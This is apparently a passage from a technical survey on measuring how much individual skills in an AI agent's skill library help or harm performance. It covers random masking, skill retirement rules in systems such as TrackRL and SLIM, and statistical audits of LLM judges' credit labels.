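The probability of including each skill also affects how well the test reflects normal use. At 0.4, the agent sees about 41 of 103 skills in each run, but it sees nearly all of them in normal use. A skill that others duplicate will look more valuable in the test than it is in practice, and one that distracts the agent mainly when the prompt is crowded will look less harmful. Raising the probability to 0.9 makes the test more realistic, but only a tenth of runs lack any given skill, so detecting a 5-point effect would take about 8,700 runs instead of 3,140. *Trackable Skill Library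 Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reduces the need for separate test runs by withholding skills at random in runs that the system already needs to train the agent.

With 50 skills and the usual 5% false-alarm rate, two or three useless skills will appear to have an effect. The operator should therefore use random masking to pick candidates for removal, and then compare the full library with the reduced one in new paired runs. If two of the candidates do the same job, this comparison will show the loss from removing both.

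## Tracking a skill's value as models and libraries change

A skill's measured effect applies to the model, tasks and library used in the test. All three can change, so even an accurate measurement can go out of date.

### How a measurement expires

A skill may become less useful because the model learns what it teaches, either through further training or because the operator switches to a newer version. The tasks may also shift towards ones the skill doesn't suit. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents scored an average of 0.862 with the skill for the right family of tasks, 0.764 with the initial skill and 0.686 with a skill for the wrong family. Another skill may also make it redundant. Either of the duplicates in the previous section raises the pass rate from 40% to 70% on its own, but using both doesn't raise it further.

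A skill's value can change a great deal from one model to another. *Beyond Gain* reports tests of the same skills with four open-weight models. The verdict on whether a model could do without a skill differed between any two models in 14% to 23% of cases, but between reruns of the same model in only 5% to 9%. Of the skills that a rule would retire for one model, 19% to 32% still worked for another.

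An effect near zero is also ambiguous, as the two pass rates behind it show:

| Without the skill | With the skill | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent no longer needs the skill, or never did | Retire it for this model |
| Low | High | The skill works | Keep it |
| Low | Low | Neither the model nor the skill is good enough | Repair or replace it |
| High | Low | The skill does harm | Remove it or narrow its condition |

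The effect is near zero in both the first row and the third. *Beyond Gain* cites a test of 49 public software-engineering skills in which 39 made no difference to the pass rate. For 24 of those, the agent passed every task both with and without the skill. For the other 15, it failed some tasks either way. An operator should therefore store both pass rates, since the difference alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A run with no skills shows whether the model can now do the task unaided or another skill is providing the same help.

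### Random supply within a group of attempts

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, describes TrackRL, which measures skills continuously while it trains a model. Ding and colleagues point out that you can't tell from success rates in this kind of training whether the skills or the model improved. TrackRL separates the two by comparing the same model version's attempts at the same task.

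At each training step, the model attempts 16 tasks eight times each. TrackRL selects up to three skills for planning the whole task and up to three for each situation that comes up during it. In each attempt, it supplies each selected skill with a probability of one half. It also reserves one of the eight attempts at each task to run without any planning skills and one to run without any situation skills.

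Suppose that in one group, $n_1$ attempts had a skill and $c_1$ of them succeeded, while $n_0$ attempts lacked it and $c_0$ succeeded. The group contributes a difference $d$ with a weight $w$:

$$d = \frac{c_1}{n_1} - \frac{c_0}{n_0}, \qquad w = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1 + n_0}.$$

The weight is largest when the group splits evenly, because an uneven split gives a noisier difference. Here are two groups:

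| Group | With the skill | Without the skill | Difference | Weight | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | +0.467 | 1.875 | +0.875 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.250 | 2 | −0.500 |
| Total | | | | 3.875 | +0.375 |

The pooled effect is 0.375 / 3.875, or about +0.10. TrackRL's formula gives it a standard error of 0.36, so two groups are far too few to tell whether the skill helps.

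### Giving old evidence less weight

TrackRL multiplies its stored totals by 0.98 at every training step, so a comparison loses half its weight in about 34 steps. If group A were 34 steps older than group B, the pooled effect would be −0.02 instead of +0.10.

Discounting limits how precise the estimate can become. With one evenly split group per step and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error levels off at about 3.6 points, so an effect of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from zero, however long the training ran.

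There is little evidence on how much history to keep. *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) tested this for a system that edits its library based on a summary of the agent's recent behaviour. Summarising the last 16 tasks gave success rates 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than summarising the full history, a difference of at most about one task out of the 70 in the test.

A steady discount suits a model that changes a little at every step, but a deployed model usually changes all at once, when the provider releases a new version. It then makes more sense to start a new record for each version and use the old estimates only to decide which skills to test first.

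### Trial, removal and retirement

TrackRL also estimates how well the model does without a skill. If it selected the skill but withheld it in $n$ attempts, and $c$ of those succeeded, the estimate and its standard error are

$$m = \frac{c+1}{n+2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(m) = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}.$$

In the two groups above, 4 of the 7 attempts without the skill succeeded, so $m$ is 0.56 with a standard error of 0.16. TrackRL discounts these counts too. It uses $m$ only for planning skills, because an agent can succeed without a situation skill by recovering later in the task.

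With $u$ for the pooled effect, the rules are:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Keep on trial | The skill has had fewer than 10 comparisons |
| Remove as harmful | $u + 2\,\mathrm{SE}(u) < 0$ |
| Retire as no longer needed | $u \le 0$, and $m - 2\,\mathrm{SE}(m)$ is at least 0.5 and at least the model's success rate on that type of task with no planning skills |
| Evict to save space | The pool holds more than 300 skills and $u \le 0$, lowest first |

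Comparing with the rate for that type of task prevents TrackRL from retiring a skill just because its tasks are easy. If the model later loses what it learned from a retired skill, TrackRL can write a similar one.

The removal and retirement rules require strong evidence, but few skills left the library because of them. In a run that started from the untrained model, TrackRL retired 14 skills and deleted 497, mostly to save space. The eviction rule has no margin. If a skill truly adds 5 points and the pass rate is near 50%, its estimate will be zero or negative about a third of the time after 10 evenly split comparisons. The removal rule has a margin, but TrackRL checks it at every step, which gives a harmless skill many chances to cross the threshold by chance.

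### Results and three skill histories

On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, the model trained with TrackRL succeeded 78.1% of the time. A version that supplied or withheld all the retrieved skills together, without tracking them individually, reached 61.7%. A model trained without a library reached 58.6%. These rates are consistent with 100, 79 and 75 successes in 128 tasks.

The 16-point gain from tracking is nearly three standard errors, counting only the randomness in the choice of test tasks. But results also vary between training runs, and the paper doesn't report by how much. One rival method ended at 62.1% when one language model wrote its skills and at 11.7% when another did.

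The paper traces three skills through training:

- TrackRL removed a situation skill at step 91, when its effect had reached −0.11 and the upper bound had fallen below zero.
- It retired a planning skill at step 39. The estimate of success without the skill had risen from 0.5 to 0.97, and its effect had stayed at zero.
- It kept another situation skill to the end, with an effect of +0.07 after 310 comparisons and an interval above zero.

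The second history could come from a model that absorbed the skill or from one that never needed it. The formula for $m$ gives 0.5 before there is any evidence, so $m$ would rise over time even if the model never needed the skill. About 31 successes in a row without the skill would raise it to 0.97. Retiring the skill is reasonable in either case.

The results by type of task are better evidence of absorption. On tasks that involve finding one object and putting it somewhere, the model's success rate without skills rose from 66% to 81% during training, while the skills' effect fell from 0.09 to 0.04. On cleaning tasks, success without skills stayed between 21% and 32%, and the skills' effect stayed at 0.10. On tasks with two objects, the skills had no effect, although success without skills rose from 16% to 39%. A rule based only on the effect would treat the skills for two-object tasks as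 no longer needed, although they had never worked.

All these figures come from training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, that model reached 23.2% with TrackRL's skills, while GPT-5.6-Luna, which wrote the skills, reached 83.9% without any. Skills that help a small model may be useless to a stronger one. A deployed agent also normally attempts each task only once, so to measure a skill's value, an operator would have to pay for repeated attempts or randomise across different tasks.

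### Measuring again after each removal

*Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out tests during training to decide which skills to retire. Every ten steps, its system, SLIM, picks a few frequently used skills. For each one, it measures how much success drops without it on the development tasks that use it, and averages that drop with earlier results. SLIM retires a skill once the average has been below 0.1 percentage points for three tests in a row and the skill has been used enough (at least 30 times on ALFWorld).

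After each retirement, SLIM repeats the retrieval and measures the new baseline before it tests the next skill, which keeps it from retiring both skills when either can substitute for the other. If SLIM retires one of the two duplicates, it then measures an effect of 30 points for the other. Even if that measurement counted for only a tenth of the average, the result would be 3 points, well above the threshold.

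The order of testing determines which duplicate survives, so SLIM may keep the worse one. TrackRL instead protects the pair by withholding skills at random, which gives each duplicate an effect of 15 points.

Shen and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a series of retirements can reduce performance. The limit depends on the measurement error, which is large in practice. With 32 independent pairs of runs, their formula allows an error of up to 48 points at 95% confidence, so the limit guarantees little at that sample size.

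SLIM reached 87.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 73.4% when it never retired skills and 68.8% when it made its decisions at random. Its library grew from 38 skills to 46, then shrank to 21. How often the agent used a skill was a poor guide to its value. Disabling one rarely used cleaning skill lowered success by 25 points on the tasks that used it, while disabling one of the most frequently used skills lowered success by only 6.

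A rival method, Skill0, removes every skill by the end of training, whether or not the model has absorbed it. After it removed the last skills, success on the development tasks fell from 92.2% to 76.6% by the next check. On separate test tasks, its final model had a success rate of 74.2%, close to the 72.7% that SLIM's model achieved with its skills turned off. SLIM's advantage therefore came from the skills it had kept.

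### Testing retirement decisions on later use

*Beyond Gain* proposes using the agent's score without a skill to decide whether to retire it. A language model writes a task that calls for what the skill teaches but doesn't reveal it. The agent attempts the task three times without the skill, and the rule retires the skill if the average score is at least 0.8. A high score might only mean that the task is easy, so at least one other model must score more than 0.1 higher with the skill than without it. Only 53% of the high-scoring tasks passed this check.

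They compared this rule with ASSAY's, which retires skills whose average effect is close to zero. To keep the comparison fair, they made each decision on one task and checked it on another task for the same skill. In 29 decisions where the agent scored low both with and without the skill, ASSAY's rule retired the skill 45% of the time and the new rule 14%. This is a harsh test of ASSAY, which normally averages over 15 tasks instead of relying on one. Requiring the agent to score at least 0.7 with a skill before ASSAY's rule can retire it cut ASSAY's share to 7%. An operator who already has paired runs can add that condition without new runs.

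The researchers then tested the decisions on later use. They deleted the skills that each rule would retire and ran the agent on 81 *SkillsBench* tasks:

| Skills deleted | Points lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18, chosen by the score without the skill | −0.2 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| 31, chosen by a version of ASSAY's rule | 0.6 | −1.7 to 3.1 |
| All | 19.1 | 11.3 to 27.0 |

The last row shows that the benchmark can detect the loss of useful skills. The new rule could still do harm, because its 18 skills belonged to only 17 of the tasks, and the interval includes an average loss of about 11 points on those. The test also doesn't show that the new rule is better than ASSAY's, since neither caused a detectable loss.

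For a new model, the operator can reuse the tasks and run only the attempts without the skill, which costs 61% less than starting again. The researchers estimate that testing each skill once on each of three tasks would misclassify 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for testing it three times on one task.

### Effects that outlast the task

Tracking a skill for months may not measure its long-term contribution. TrackRL and SLIM repeat their comparisons over time, but each comparison covers only the current task. A skill can also affect later tasks through the files, memories or new skills it leaves behind.

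Suppose a skill tells the agent to save a reusable script. The script doesn't help on the first task, but it raises the chance of success on every later one from 50% to 70%. If all attempts share a workspace, later attempts without the skill benefit from the script too, so randomly withholding the skill will show almost no effect. The operator would see the benefit by running the same 20 tasks in two separate workspaces, one with the skill and one without. The first would average 13.8 successes and the second 10, a gain of 19 percentage points in the success rate.

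TrackRL's results suggest that such effects can be large. The model trained with a skill library succeeded 72.7% of the time with skills turned off at test time, compared with 58.6% for the model trained without a library. The skills seem to have helped the model learn, but no skill's measured effect includes this 14-point gain. TrackRL also writes new skills only from failed attempts, so a skill that prevents failures changes which skills TrackRL writes later.

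*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rewards delayed effects directly. It trains a model to edit a skill library after each task in a series of related tasks, starting with an empty library. The main part of the reward is average success on the tasks after the first. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, this training raised success on ALFWorld from 53.1% to 61.2%. But all the edits in a series receive the same credit, so a useless skill scores as well as a useful one from the same series.

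Xiong and Tan credit only edits that could have made a difference. An edit counts only if a later task retrieved the changed skill, or would have retrieved the old version, and the agent then acted differently from how it usually acts without skills. They measured the benefit by undoing individual edits and comparing paired runs on later tasks. Their system's edits raised success by 2.67 percentage points on average, compared with 1.67 for edits by SkillOS. With 200 comparisons for each of three models, those averages are 16 and 10 extra successes in 600, so the difference between the systems could easily be chance.

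This study comes closer than the others to measuring the delayed effects of single changes to a library, but it leaves out indirect effects. If one edit creates a skill and a later edit rewrites it, the first edit gets no credit for what the rewritten skill achieves. The study also excludes files and memories that the agent leaves behind.

Delayed effects can be harmful too. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, 14 of the 46 updates that one method accepted lowered performance on a different family of tasks. Agents may also improve over a series of tasks for reasons that have little to do with skills. On *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five series of 100 linked tasks, agents that only kept earlier work and feedback in their context did about as well on average as agents that maintained skills.

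To measure a skill's delayed effects, an operator should make two copies of the agent's whole state, including its files, memory and library, and run the same series of tasks from each. Only one copy should have the skill, but both should be able to save files, form memories and write new skills. The operator should run several series with the tasks in different orders, because Xiong and Tan found that task order alone could change the success rate by up to 3.3 points. Each series should count as one observation, because everything the agent saves makes its later results depend on its earlier ones.

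## Checking the judge's labels against measured effects

Paired runs and random masking measure a skill's effect directly, but few operators have the resources to keep measuring every skill in a large library. A judge can label every trace with little compute. An audit measures the effects of a sample of labelled skills to find out how far to trust the judge's labels on the rest.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose a standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. Such a claim needs either reruns in which only the suspected cause changes, or a method of attribution that someone has validated on a representative set of cases with such reruns. An audit could bring a judge's credit labels up to the second option. It has six steps:

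1. Freeze the judge's model and prompt and the rule for combining its labels, and give every skill an overall label.
2. Draw a random sample of skills with known probabilities from every label, including neutral.
3. Run the agent with and without each sampled skill.
4. Compare the measured effects with the labels.
5. Use the comparison to correct the figures for the whole library.
6. Repeat the audit when the agent's model, the judge or the tasks change.

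### What an audit can test

An audit can test whether labels are right on average, but not whether one label on one trace is right, because a single attempt doesn't reveal a skill's effect. Skills labelled helpful should raise the success rate, those labelled harmful should lower it, and those labelled neutral should make little difference.

Some of the gap in measured effect between skills labelled helpful and those labelled harmful would appear even if the judge ignored the trace and looked only at whether the attempt passed. Suppose half of all skills raise the chance of success from 60% to 90%, and the other half leave it at 60%. Consider a rule that labels a skill helpful after every pass and harmful after every failure. In 100 attempts with each kind of skill, it gives 150 helpful labels, 90 of them to useful skills, and 50 harmful labels, 10 of them to useful skills. The average effect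 of the skills is 18 points across the helpful labels and 6 points across the harmful ones. The rule separates the groups only because attempts with useful skills pass more often. An operator should apply it to the same traces as the judge and check that the judge separates the groups better. A positive average effect among skills labelled harmful is also a sign that the labels are unreliable.

If the judge estimates the chance of success without the skill, as in the earlier example prompt, the audit can check that estimate too. Over a random sample of attempts, the average estimate should match the measured success rate without the skill.

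### Drawing the sample

Suppose a judge has labelled 160 of 1,000 skills harmful. The operator measures the effects of half of those skills and a tenth of the others. Assume for now that the measurements show exactly which of the measured skills are harmful.

| Judge's label | Skills | Measured | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 80 | 35 | 70 |
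| Any other label | 840 | 84 | 3 | 30 |

Each measured skill counts for 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a skill in the first row counts as 2 and a skill in the second counts as 10. With these weights, the library has about 100 harmful skills. The judge caught 70 of them, so its sensitivity is 70%. It cleared 810 of the 900 other skills, so its specificity is 90%. Without the weights, the judge would seem to catch 35 of 38 harmful skills (92%) and clear only 81 of 126 others (64%).

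An audit of only the flagged skills would have missed the estimated 30 harmful skills with other labels. That estimate is the least certain number in the table. Finding 3 harmful skills in a sample of 84 is compatible with about 6 to 85 in the whole group of 840, so the judge's sensitivity could be between about 45% and 92%. Measuring more unflagged skills would narrow both ranges. The sample should also include skills the system has already disabled, since it collects no other evidence about them.

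The operator must not use the audited skills to improve the judge. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns that adjusting the prompt after looking at even a few disagreements makes a judge look better on those cases than it will be on new ones. This warning is about judges checked against human labels, but it applies equally to judges checked against measured effects.

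### Measuring the effects

Measuring a skill's effect requires new attempts, separate from the one the judge used to label it. Suppose a skill has no effect, the agent passes half of its attempts, and the judge labelled the skill harmful after a failure. If that failure counts as one of five runs with the skill, the expected pass rate with the skill is 40%, compared with 50% without it. The skill then appears to lower the pass rate by 10 points, which wrongly supports the judge's label.

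Starting each run from the beginning of the task is safest. Restoring a saved state from the middle of a trace avoids repeating the earlier steps, but the operator then has to check that the state was restored correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and continued from them with a fixed program in place of a language model. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem. The final result of the task was the same in every case, so the experiment doesn't establish whether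 such differences would bias a measured effect.

Detecting a 10-point effect for one skill takes about 390 runs in each arm, as calculated earlier, but estimating the average effect of a group of skills takes far fewer runs per skill. Suppose the operator does ten runs with and ten runs without each of the 80 sampled skills labelled harmful, each run on a different task. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points across skills, the standard error of the group's average effect after those 1,600 runs is about 2.7 points.

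### How noise makes a judge look worse

The sign of a sampled skill's measured effect is often wrong when there are few runs, so counting how many of the judge's labels match it is an unreliable check. Shuyang Zhang works through a case in which an agent passes half of its attempts on every task, with or without a skill. With three runs in each arm, the runs with the skill do worse on 34% of the tasks, even though the skill harms none of them. Adding tasks makes this figure more stable but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

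The same problem appears in real measurements. In a pilot for a training method, *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured each skill's effect on a task twice. The two measurements had opposite signs in 23% of cases with one run per condition, and still in 16% with eight.

Such noise can make even a perfect judge look poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 skills are harmful, and the measurements flag 80% of those and 10% of the rest, or 170 skills in total. A perfect judge flags only the 100 harmful skills, which include 80 of the 170, so its sensitivity would appear to be 47%.

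If the judge's errors are independent of errors in the measurements, the judge will usually look worse than it is. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, strongly correlated errors can make a classifier look better than it is. Reusing the attempts that the judge labelled to measure effects is one way to create correlated errors.

Comparing the average effects of the groups avoids the problem, because chance differences in both directions cancel out. An operator who needs a count of harmful skills can adapt Shuyang Zhang's advice on counting harmed tasks by reporting both the share of skills whose whole confidence interval is below zero and the share whose interval includes any values below zero. The true share of harmful skills among those measured lies between the two, provided the intervals are wide enough to hold for all the skills at once.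 None of the studies in Zhang's review reported either figure.

*TRACER* (2026) includes one of the few comparisons between credit estimates and measured effects. The system learns how much of each tool's output an agent should keep in its context. A trained model predicts how keeping one tool's output in full would change the later cost of the task. The paper tests these predictions by replaying the agent from saved states with and without that change, using three pairs of runs per case. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 84% of cases, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured differences. Some of the mismatches are probably measurement errors, since there were so few runs per case.

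### Correcting the number of harmful skills

An operator can use the judge's error rates to correct its counts in a later batch of labels without new measurements. If a share $\pi$ of skills is harmful, the judge flags a share

$$p = \mathrm{Se}\,\pi + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\pi),$$

where $\mathrm{Se}$ is its sensitivity and $\mathrm{Sp}$ its specificity. Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

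$$\pi = \frac{p+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

If a judge labels 16% of skills harmful, catches 70% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the rest, the estimated share of harmful skills is (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%. In a library of 1,000 skills, the judge flags 70 of the 100 harmful ones and 90 of the 900 others. Only 44% of the flagged skills are harmful, and the formula can't be used to tell which ones. Disabling all 160 would remove more harmless skills than harmful ones.

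The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity were 85% instead of 90%, the same 16% would correspond to about 2% harmful skills, and if it were 95%, to 17%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance that includes this uncertainty:

$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\frac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}+\pi^2\frac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}.$$

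Here $n$ is the number of skills with only a label, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of measured skills that were harmful and not harmful. With 1,000 labelled skills and a simple random sample of 200 measured ones, 20 of them harmful, the standard error is 4.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 18%, and most of its width comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

With very few measured cases, the formula can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports corrected rates below zero in three of four cases where the specificity was estimated from three labels. The formula also fails if the judge flags nothing. The automatic check on the food-ordering agent described earlier flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that the corrected number of defects is then zero or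 less, whatever the check's sensitivity.

The same formula can correct the judge's estimated sensitivity for errors in the measurements. Suppose the judge has 70% sensitivity, the measurements flag 80% of harmful skills and 10% of the rest, and their errors are independent. The measurements flag 170 of the 1,000 skills, including 65 of the 160 that the judge flagged, so the judge seems to catch only 38% of harmful skills. The formula gives 100 harmful skills among all 1,000 and 70 among the judge's 160, so the corrected sensitivity is 70%, the true value. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas of this kind for medical tests.

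This second correction requires knowing how often the measurements are wrong, which depends on the sizes of the true effects. An operator can simulate the rate of false alarms for skills with no effect, but usually has to guess how often harmful skills are missed.

### Combining a few measurements with many labels

Prediction-powered inference is a way to correct the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. It needs a number from the judge for every skill, such as its estimated effect $f$, and a measured effect $y$ for a random sample. With $n$ skills that have only the judge's estimate and $m$ that also have a measurement, the corrected average effect is

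$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(f_j - y_j).$$

The second term is the judge's average error on the measured skills. Suppose the judge's average estimate is +12 points for the unmeasured skills and +13 for the measured ones, and the measured average is +6. The judge overestimates by 7 points, so the corrected average is +5. Noise in the individual measurements widens the interval around this result but doesn't bias it, so the correction doesn't require classifying any skill as harmful or not.

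If the judge's estimates are poor, subtracting its errors can add more noise than it removes. A tuned version of the method therefore gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unmeasured}} - \bar f_{\text{measured}}).$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the measured average, +6, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original formula's result, +5. Software sets $\lambda$ to the value that makes the result most precise.

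*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each method for yes-or-no labels. The table applies its formulas to the share of harmful skills, with the same judge as before, 200 skills measured without error and another 1,000 with only the judge's labels.

| Method | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| Measured skills alone | 2.1 |
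| Rogan-Gladen formula | 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.7 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.9 |

Two of the three corrections are less precise than ignoring the judge. The tuned version is better, but only by as much as measuring about 50 more skills would be. Arawjo gives a formula for this gain. If $r$ is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the measurements, and $N$ is the total number of skills, $m$ measured skills are worth about

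$$\frac{m}{1 - r^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

without a judge. Arawjo recommends an $r^2$ of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using. In the table's example it is 0.24.

Noisy measurements limit this gain even for an excellent judge. If true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points and the operator measures each skill with ten runs per arm, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of about 22 points. A judge that knew every true effect would then have an $r^2$ of only 0.17 with the measured effects. With 100 of 1,000 skills measured, its estimates would help as much as measuring about 18 more skills. With 100 runs per arm, they would help as much as measuring about 150 more, but the audit would take 20,000 runs instead of 2,000.

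Arawjo also recommends collecting at least 30 reference labels per condition and correcting the judge's results even when the judge agrees closely with those labels. In simulations with yes-or-no labels, analyses that used the judge's uncorrected labels could have a false-positive rate of about 37% even with a kappa of 0.81.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula still works when the share of harmful skills in the new batch differs from that in the audited one, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, requires the measured skills to be a random sample of the skills in question.

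### Testing the decision on separate runs

An operator can also test the decisions based on the labels. Zhong and colleagues did this for SkillScaffold, published in October 2026, which uses skills to train a model and then removes them. For each task, the model makes four attempts without a skill and writes four candidate skills based on them. The system then compares how likely the model is to produce each recorded attempt with and without a candidate skill in its context. A candidate scores well if it makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The score is calculated from traces using the model's own likelihoods, not a judge's verdict.

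To check the score, Zhong and colleagues applied four rules to the same tasks and candidates, and measured success in separate runs:

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Supply no skill | 61.8% |
| Supply a random candidate | 60.1% |
| Supply the candidate with the highest score | 63.0% |
| Supply that candidate only if its score is positive | 67.6% |

Most of the gain came from identifying when to supply nothing. The measured effects also rose with the score when the researchers sorted the candidates into five groups. They don't state the uncertainty in the four success rates, and the 1.2-point gain from ranking alone could be due to chance. In a separate test, shuffling the scores among the candidates during training lowered the final model's success on ALFWorld from 94.8% to 82.8%, which suggests the scores contain information about particular skills.

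The tests of HiSME's filter and ASSAY lacked a control like the random candidate. An operator could use the same kind of control to test a judge's "harmful" labels, by removing the skills with that label and comparing the results with those from removing the same number of skills at random. This takes far fewer runs than measuring each skill, but it doesn't show which labels are wrong.

### Error rates that do not carry over to another agent

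An audit of one agent's traces may not hold for another agent. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge mark two models' answers to the same biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where 0 is no better than guessing. In this test, correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on just one model's answers could reverse the comparison and give a confidence interval that excluded the correct result.

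*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, November 2026) explains why this happens with agents. A judge's errors can depend on the length of a trace, the type of task and the number of tool calls. Agents differ in all three, so a judge can have different error rates for two agents even when their identities are hidden from it. The paper cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of traces but only 18% to 48% in the longest third.

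If the audited error rates are $\mathrm{Se}_0$ and $\mathrm{Sp}_0$ and the rates for the new agent are $\mathrm{Se}$ and $\mathrm{Sp}$, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is wrong by

$$\frac{\pi(\mathrm{Se}-\mathrm{Se}_0) + (1-\pi)(\mathrm{Sp}_0-\mathrm{Sp})}{\mathrm{Se}_0+\mathrm{Sp}_0-1},$$

even with unlimited data. Suppose the judge from the example clears 90% of the skills that do no harm on the first agent's traces but only 80% on the second's. With 10% harmful skills, it flags 25% of the second agent's skills, and the formula with the old error rates gives 25% instead of 10%.

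One remedy is to estimate separate error rates for each kind of trace, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated traces into 48 kinds by length, task and tool use. The kinds with enough successes and failures covered only 21% of the new agent's work with 600 audited traces, and 80% with 4,800.

When the audit doesn't cover some of the traces, the result should be a range. In one of the paper's examples, the judge's error rates were unknown for the 20% of an agent's traces that were long, and successes among the other traces were 44.5% of all attempts. The agent could have failed or passed all of the long traces, so its success rate was between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short traces to the long ones gave 43.1%, which is below the range. An operator who has audited credit labels only on short tasks should likewise report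 a range for the share of harmful skills. The low end assumes that none of the skills in the long tasks were harmful, and the high end assumes that all of them were.

A random audit of the new agent's own traces is better than either remedy. Ameur and colleagues predict each result from the trace and the judge's verdict, and then correct the predictions with the audited cases:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat m_i)\right].$$

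Here $\hat m_i$ is the prediction for case $i$, $Y_i$ is the true result, $\varphi_i$ is the known chance of auditing the case, and $R_i$ is 1 if the case was audited and 0 otherwise. This estimator extends prediction-powered inference to samples where cases have unequal chances of selection, such as the earlier sample of half the flagged skills and a tenth of the others. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, as long as every case has some chance of selection and no case's prediction uses its own audited result.

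In a simulated comparison of four agents, the estimates that reused one pair of error rates were off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Random audits kept the average error of each agent's estimate below 0.3 points. These results are semi-synthetic, and the test on real agents with live judges had not yet been run. The method also deals with verdicts on whether an agent succeeded, but for credit labels each audit would have to measure a skill's effect, which takes more than one run and gives a much noisier result than an expert's verdict.

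Correcting a judge's labels with a random audit can make some estimates less accurate. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used language models to label online conversations, then estimated patterns such as escalation from the labels. A standard correction based on 2,000 randomly chosen validation labels moved the estimates further from the true pattern in 56% of 441 cases, because the models' errors depended on the same features as the patterns. A similar problem would arise if a judge were biased against long skills and an operator used its corrected labels to test whether long skills do more harm. The audit would need to estimate error rates separately for long and short skills.

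### Monitoring and repeating the audit

An operator who audits continuously will want to check the results as they arrive and stop once they seem clear. Ordinary 95% intervals are unreliable when used this way, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. In 200 simulated series of up to 3,000 episodes, checked after every episode, the ordinary interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the series.

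Ameur and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are valid at every moment simultaneously. For each possible success rate, the software keeps a running score that starts at 1. It updates the score after each episode so that the score for the true rate stays the same on average. That score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the software can rule out any rate whose score reaches 20. In the simulation, all the intervals contained the true value in 99.5% of the series, but they were wider than ordinary intervals.

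The guarantee applies to one unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks. If the operator updates the agent's model or the mix of tasks shifts, the software has to start a new sequence. Otherwise it would average over two different agents or two task mixes.

How much of an audit must be repeated depends on what changed. If the judge changes, the operator needs no new runs, because the measured effects don't depend on the judge. The new judge can label the stored traces, and the operator can compare those labels with the existing measurements. However, repeatedly choosing between judges on the same sample would eventually favour one that fits the sample by luck. If the agent's model changes, both the effects and the traces change, so the operator has to measure again. If new kinds of tasks appear, the operator only needs to sample and measure skills on those tasks, because the old measurements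 remain valid for the old ones.
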